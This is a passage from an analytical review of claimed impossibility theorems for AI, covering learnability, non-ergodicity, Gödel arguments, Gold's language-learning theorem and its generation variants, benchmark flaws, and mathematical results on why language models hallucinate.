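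Even a program that always gives the same reply could beat chance by the required margin. There are more than 10¹⁴⁰ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so a random string is almost never something a person would write, but "Sorry, what do you mean?" might be a reasonable reply in one conversation out of a hundred. If that share doesn't fall sharply as conversations get longer, the program meets the requirement, and real human behavior can't be one of the distributions on which every fast method fails.

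Van Rooij and colleagues present their low standard as a concession to Dr. Ingenia that strengthens the theorem. It does so for arbitrary distributions, but it also makes the theorem harder to apply to people, because if no fast method can gain even a slight advantage, almost all of the behavior must look like noise.

Finding an unlearnable human behavior wouldn't be enough to repair the proof. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no efficient learner can predict the result without the key. But a learner could guess in those situations and still do well in the rest. Guerzhoy considers a similar repair and replies that the behavior would have to be interesting in its own right. He adds that people usually do long calculations on paper, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps, as it did for parities.

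The article's claim that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" is also weaker than it sounds. If each situation is described by 100 bits, a system that is right in 99% of situations would still be wrong in about 10²⁸ of them.

If the argument worked, it would also show that children cannot learn to behave like other people, which they do from a limited number of examples. If cognition is computation, as the theorem assumes, then a child's brain is carrying out an efficient learning method. Children probably inherit a suitable bias from evolution, but the theorem is supposed to cover every method, including those that start with a good bias. Whether engineers can find an equally useful bias is an empirical question.

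### Worst cases and larger computers

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity No Bar to AI* replies to arguments of this kind more generally. It argues that a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be solvable approximately, in special cases, or with more computation. These points are not equally strong against the Ingenia theorem. Approximation doesn't help, because the theorem already covers programs that do only slightly better than chance.

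Special cases of a hard problem can still be solvable. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points, known as the traveling salesman problem, is NP-hard, but researchers have found the provably shortest trip through 85,900 points in a computer-chip design. Human behavior could likewise be easy to learn even though some distributions are not.

How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the required computation grows. If it doubles with each additional bit, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more bits. If it grows by 10% per bit, the same computer can handle about 145 more. Both rates are exponential, so we can't find a problem's practical limit just from knowing that it is exponential. The Ingenia theorem doesn't give a growth rate for learning human behavior.

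### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue for impossibility on different grounds. Their claim concerns whether suitable models exist, not how long it takes to find them. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Its main steps are of very different kinds:

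| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. | True by definition, if "model" includes a trained network |
| Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in its natural and social environment. | Empirical |
| Such systems are non-ergodic. | Empirical |
| Low error on past data doesn't guarantee low error if the source of the data changes. | Mathematical |
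| No mathematical model, whether written by people or learned by a machine, can capture such a system well enough for AGI. | A philosophical claim and a prediction, without a proof |

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% per round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000 because a few are extremely lucky, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

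Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning's usual guarantee, which assumes that training data and later data come from the same distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its environment keep producing situations outside the training distribution, so good performance in training and testing does not guarantee good performance later.

That much is correct, but the absence of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. Hume's problem of induction identified the same lack of a guarantee, and it affects people as well as machines. Non-ergodicity is also different from unpredictability. In the gamble, a learner could estimate the two multipliers and their probabilities from a few hundred rounds, then calculate the range of outcomes for any future player. Fair coin flips are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one. Landgrebe and Smith say, correctly, that the gamble doesn't generalize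 to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone can't support their conclusion, which depends on the last step in the table.

They also write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. They describe themselves as strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can have this ability, but they deny that a computer can. A brain does this without anyone writing down a model of it, and they would need to show why a trained network can't.

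### Two theoretical objections

Defenders of AGI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorems, by which a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith answer that these theorems don't show that training will find the right weights, that they cover only fixed functions on bounded regions, and that human behavior may not be a fixed function.

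Landgrebe and Smith's first answer, which rests on the difference between expressivity and learnability, is right. The third is less convincing. A person's response to a remark depends on the whole conversation and on earlier experience, but a function can take these as inputs. If the response is partly random, a network can output probabilities instead. Neither the universal approximation theorems nor Landgrebe and Smith's answers settle whether AGI is possible.

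A second objection comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is a conjecture. They add that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could measure all this. Even an exact simulation, they argue, would reproduce only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

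The point about measurement is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. The last point is weaker, because a person also follows a single course of events and can't predict an open environment. An exact simulation of someone's brain, given suitable inputs, would respond as that person would. If so, a computer can run an intelligent program, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone can find one. A proof that nobody can find one would have to be about learning or engineering, and Landgrebe and Smith don't offer such a proof.

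### Benchmarks as evidence

Landgrebe and Smith also reject rising test scores as evidence of general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after OpenAI researchers audited 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions had been in the training data.

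Leaked answers raise the score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith compare scores above 70% on this benchmark with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which its designers built to limit leaks, but acknowledge that the newer test is also harder. The 23% was the best score when the test came out in 2025, and later models have scored higher.

Landgrebe and Smith make a similar case against Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

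These are good reasons to distrust individual scores. Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible. They also accept that models continue to make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist leaks.

But they also predict that new, constantly refreshed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences "absent from their training material". Existing evidence contradicts this prediction if it is taken literally. The random strings in Singhal and colleagues' parity test had almost certainly never appeared anywhere before, yet GPT-5-Thinking solved it. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a parity is a fixed puzzle, unlike the open-ended situations they have in mind, but that would make their prediction much narrower.

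### Does a machine need a perfect model?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) criticizes the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book. He separates two meanings of "cannot". In the epistemic sense, we know of no mathematical method for modeling complex systems completely. In the logical sense, no such method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith make the logical claim but support only the epistemic one.

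The book itself cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any program designed to do this would give a wrong answer about another program built to do the opposite of what it predicts. Rapaport points out that the book has no comparable proof about complex systems. Instead, it relies on our present ignorance and on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. He suggests that before Newton and Leibniz, people might equally have said that nobody could invent anything like calculus.

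He also objects that AGI doesn't require a perfect model. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need to track every atom of gas, and doing so would only get in the way. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety to match them. People also misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies, and a machine only has to perform somewhere within the range of human ability.

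The more damaging of the two objections is that an intelligent machine needs to respond sensibly, which is easier than predicting exactly what a particular person would do. Two people can hold a conversation although neither can predict what the other will say next. Landgrebe and Smith ask for a model that predicts what a complex system will do, so this objection applies even if they are right about mathematics.

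In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behavior needs the whole system to function, since even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair the brain. This shows how much a brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts.

The book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. It came out in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Rapaport allowed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was writing. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then. They still make mistakes, but there was enough data to train them to hold useful conversations on almost any subject.

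Rapaport doesn't show that AGI is feasible. He leaves open how closely a partial model must match the world before a machine can act as well as a person, and no theorem here settles that.

### Incompleteness

A much older argument relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved that if a formal system has mechanical rules, includes enough arithmetic and never contradicts itself, some true statement of arithmetic has no proof in that system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, and that the human mind must therefore be more than a machine.

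However, a system's Gödel statement is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent. A person who can't tell whether a complicated system is consistent can't tell whether its Gödel statement is true either. Both people and machines can prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent.

Such limits reveal little about intelligence, since people have them too. For example, Anna can't truthfully assert the sentence "Anna will never truthfully assert this sentence," because doing so would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, and everyone else can truthfully assert it, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than Anna.

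*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, applies an incompleteness argument to language models. It claims that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system has at least one theorem that it can't produce by itself. The proof assumes that what a system can derive is always decidable, which is false for systems of the kind Gödel studied. Buono accepts that human reasoning, if modeled as a finite system, has the same limit, and says he doesn't claim that language models are more limited than people. He also thinks that practical language models probably don't meet the theorem's condition on expressiveness, although a model combined with a proof checker might.

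Language models may also fail the other condition, consistency, because they sometimes assert a claim in one conversation and deny it in another. Like mathematicians, they can guess, make mistakes and correct them. A system that did satisfy Gödel's conditions would be unable to prove one specially constructed statement, but it could still be better than any person at every task people care about.

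## Impossibility theorems about learning language and avoiding false statements

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no method can learn certain simple collections of languages from valid sentences alone. Gold required the learner to settle on exactly the right language. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan required the learner only to produce new valid sentences, and proved that this is possible for any list of infinite languages. Recent theorems about false statements by language models depend just as much on how success is defined.

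### Gold's theorem

In these theorems, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner starts with a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives the target's strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string of the target eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target.

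Suppose the first candidate language contains only the string a, the second contains a and aa, the third contains a, aa and aaa, and so on. One further candidate contains every string of a's. An adversary can defeat any learner by showing a repeatedly until the learner names the first language, then aa until it names the second, then aaa until it names the third, and so on. If the learner never names the next language, it fails on that language despite having seen every string in it. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every string of a's, so the target is the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on it.

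The argument covers every possible rule for turning strings into guesses, so more computing power doesn't help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the impossibility extends to the regular languages, which machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

The result would change if the learner also saw every invalid string, marked as invalid. It could then always name the first candidate on the list that fits everything so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target would eventually conflict with some string, so the learner would settle on the target.

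### The argument for innate grammar

Children hear mostly valid sentences, and adults rarely correct their grammar, yet nearly all children learn their language. Some linguists and philosophers used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge that rules out most possible grammars.

Gold's theorem implies that a learner needs a suitable list of candidates or some other help. It doesn't show that the help must be inborn knowledge of grammar, or that the list must be short. The chain of finite languages is easy to learn on its own, since the learner can always name the smallest language that contains everything it has seen, but adding the infinite language makes the task impossible. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists are learnable. Each language on the list must have a finite set of its own strings that doesn't fit inside any smaller candidate contained in that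 language. The infinite language in the chain has no such set. Gold suggested that the possible human languages might form a smaller class than linguists' models allowed, or that children might receive corrections nobody had noticed.

Another reply is that children can learn from what they don't hear. Suppose the infinite language produces "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, and so on. A learner that hears 100 random strings, none longer than five letters, can be fairly confident that the target is finite, because the infinite language would produce such a sample only 4% of the time. The learner must know something about how often strings occur, though. If the infinite language could produce long strings as rarely as the adversary liked, no fixed number of examples would be enough.

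*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) cites a 2011 study by Perfors and colleagues in which a Bayesian learner with only general abilities could work out that sentences have a nested structure. Such results weaken the claim that only innate grammar could explain children's success at learning language, though they don't prove that children learn the way the Bayesian learner did.

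### Producing sentences without identifying the language

A speaker can produce valid sentences without knowing exactly which sentences are valid. Suppose the candidate languages are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all from −2 up", and so on, together with "all whole numbers". Gold's adversary defeats any learner that has to identify the target language. But a learner that only has to produce new members can always give a number larger than any it has seen.

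Most lists have no such shortcut. Generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail, because if that candidate contains the whole target and more, no example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore uses what they call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also fits. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t candidates and generates from the last critical one.

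Here the candidates are, in order, all positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 6. The target is the multiples of 3, and the algorithm always gives the smallest number it hasn't seen.

| Step | Number shown | Last critical language | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | all positive numbers | 1 | no |
| 2 | 6 | even numbers | 2 | no |
| 3 | 18 | even numbers | 2 | no |
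| 4 | 24 | multiples of 6 | 30 | yes |
| 5 | 9 | multiples of 3 | 3 | yes |

At step 3 the multiples of 3 fit the examples, but they aren't critical because they don't lie inside the even numbers. The number 9 then rules out the even numbers.

The same thing happens on every list, because only finitely many candidates come before the target, and each one that doesn't contain the whole target eventually conflicts with an example. After the last such conflict, the target is always critical. Any critical language further down the list lies inside the target, so the algorithm's output is valid whether it uses the target or one of those languages. The algorithm never determines which language is the target or when its mistakes have ended.

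The theorem places no limit on the algorithm's computing time. Suppose each valid string is an input followed by its output under a cipher with a secret key. The algorithm can eventually produce new valid strings by ruling out wrong keys, but if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient program can produce such strings.

### How much of the language a generator covers

At step 4 the algorithm gives valid answers but only considers multiples of 6. On some infinite lists it keeps moving to narrower languages. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the share of the target it produces can be zero, even though it produces infinitely many valid strings.

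Researchers have since tried several ways of requiring breadth as well as validity. The table shows their results for countable lists of infinite languages when the generator sees only valid examples.

| What the generator must do | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| Eventually produce only valid new strings | Always |
| Also be able to produce every unseen valid string | Not for most lists, with a large class of generators |
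| Instead, produce at least half the target, counted along a fixed ordering | Always |
| Instead, produce at least half of every sufficiently large region of the target | Only for some lists |

The second row comes from *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), which studies examples drawn at random. Its theorem covers generators for which a program can check whether a given string is a possible output, including models that predict one word at a time. If the possible outputs exactly matched the unseen part of the target, a program could identify the target by comparing them with the candidates. Gold and Angluin's results rule out such identification for most lists. Adding examples marked as invalid makes full breadth possible for every countable list.

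The one-half in the third row is the best possible because the adversary can show about half the strings before the generator produces them. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) write in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that a generator that produces three strings per example could aim for three quarters. They also study the stricter requirement in the last row, under which good coverage of one topic can't make up for neglecting another. For any share from zero to one half, they construct a list containing a target for which that share is the best any generator can guarantee. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, the best generator for one target may have to do worse on another.

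Relaxing validity also changes what is possible. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. For example, a generator that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but its error rate approaches zero. Under this standard, generation becomes possible for some uncountable collections of languages, although for others an adversary can make every output wrong.

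### Do language models learn impossible languages as easily?

Theorems about all learners don't establish which languages a particular learner can learn easily. In the 2023 essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions, such as English with randomly shuffled words. As Wang and Ma report, the models generally did worse on less natural languages.

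Wang and Ma ran a similar test with two artificial languages. One reverses the word order, so "The workers are using phones" becomes "Phones using are workers the". The other puts NOT at the end of sentences with an odd number of words and at the beginning of sentences with an even number. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on 10,000 simple generated sentences and on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words. The table shows the loss per token (a word or part of a word) near the end of training, with the ratio to ordinary English in brackets.

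| Training data | Ordinary English | Reversed | NOT placed by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.81 (2.19) | 1.63 (1.96) |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 3.54 (1.26) | 2.73 (0.97) |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much of the difference is due to chance. Wang and Ma acknowledge this and do not claim statistical significance.

The reversed language provides the better evidence. A sentence and its reversal contain the same information, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on both. A higher loss on the reversed language therefore suggests that it was harder for the model to learn.

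The results for NOT are harder to interpret. If a model had learned ordinary English but guessed where NOT goes, the guessing would add at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on a whole sentence. That is about 0.1 per word in sentences of six or seven words. The gap on the generated sentences was 0.80 per token, so failure to learn the rule can't explain most of it. There was almost no gap on BabyLM, but this doesn't show that the model learned the rule, because one misplaced word has little effect on the average loss of a long sentence.

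Wang and Ma also trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) and found much smaller differences between the languages. The evidence points against Chomsky's claim for GPT-2, at least for some altered languages, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has the same biases as a child.

### A wrong answer in some possible world

"Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a broader definition. They assume that every question has one correct answer, given by a computable function f. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from f on at least one question.

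Their proof uses the same method as the construction of the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of a learner's prediction. It lists all the models in some class, at every stage of training, alongside all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

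The proof defines the correct answers after listing the models, so that the answers contradict every model on the list. It shows that no computable model can learn every computable function, but not that any model must be wrong about chemistry or birthdays. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but real facts aren't chosen to contradict a list of models. They also give more natural examples, such as listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes time exponential in n. A fast model can't complete that list when n is large, but it can avoid a false statement by outputting that it can't.

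A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. Any probability distribution over questions puts almost all its weight on some finite set of them, and a model that is right on that set will seldom be wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that models can become this reliable with enough good training data. The required amount could be far more than is practical, so this result doesn't settle how real models will perform either.

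Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. In their discussion, they accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that use outside knowledge. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) also counts refusal as failure. One of its examples is a request for a model to generate a sentence that it can't generate. The model can't do this for the same reason that Anna can't truthfully assert the sentence about herself.

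*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) concludes much more broadly that models without hallucinations are "mathematically impossible". One of its theorems uses the halting problem to prove that any model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. But the theorem requires the model to answer 0 or 1 every time. A program could avoid ever being wrong by running each input program for up to a million steps, then answering "it stops" if it stops and "I don't know" otherwise.

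Their printed proof of infinitely many errors also has a mistake. It needs to contradict each model infinitely many times, but it picks the model for question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true because Xu and colleagues' construction avoids this problem.

### Why models guess

Other theorems concern the facts people ask about. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Alan Turing's estimate for unseen events implies that about 20% of new birthday facts would be missing from the data. A model that matches this rate has to state some birthdays that aren't in the data, and since it can't know them, it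 will almost always get them wrong. Its rate of false statements should therefore be at least about 20%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result to models that can answer "I don't know". They turn the model into a test of whether an answer is valid. The test accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Half the test cases are valid answers from the training distribution, and half are random wrong ones. They prove that

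error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate of the test) − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and the probability of those answers in the training distribution.

Suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of a group of people. For these people, the training distribution gives the correct date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. There are two valid answers and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. The table compares two models.

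| Model | Error rate of the test | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" 10% of the time, otherwise a random date | 45% | 0 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Always "I don't know" | 45% | 0.9 | below zero | 0% |

The second model makes no false statements, but it is a poor imitation of the training data. Pretraining rewards imitation, so it pushes δ towards zero and produces models more like the first. Later training can change this. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond learning to predict text. Even for these, the conclusion holds only if the model is well calibrated and there are facts it can't work out from its data.

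They blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on grading. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess never scores worse on average than "I don't know". Nine of ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline.

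The mathematics shows which answers this kind of grading rewards, but not how much of the problem the grading causes. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### A system that may decline or look things up

None of these theorems proves that hallucination is inevitable for a system that may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a counterexample, a program that looks up questions in a table of correct answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It is never wrong, but it is not very useful. As with breadth in language generation, the difficulty is to answer many questions while making few mistakes, and the theorems don't determine how well a system can do both.

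Consulting sources can help a model avoid false statements, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't have to guess it. But the source may be wrong or lack the answer, or the model may misread the source, so the model still needs some way to recognize when it should decline to answer.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the way a model combines information as an auction in which the model's parts are bidders, each with some knowledge of the answer. He proves that, under certain conditions, the model can't do all of the following at once: report that knowledge truthfully, keep every relevant part involved, give the best answer, and avoid more confidence than the parts supplied.

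Extra confidence can be justified. If two independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time and both say yes, the probability of yes rises from 50% to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. In a current revision of the paper, Karpowicz says his theorem doesn't prove that the output must be false and doesn't apply to every model or question.

Karpowicz's own example shows how much his result depends on the standard of success. A model has learned that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not what they decided. It could answer that the countries were negotiating and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that this answer is truthful and uses what the model has learned, but he counts it as a compromise because a user might find it unsatisfying.
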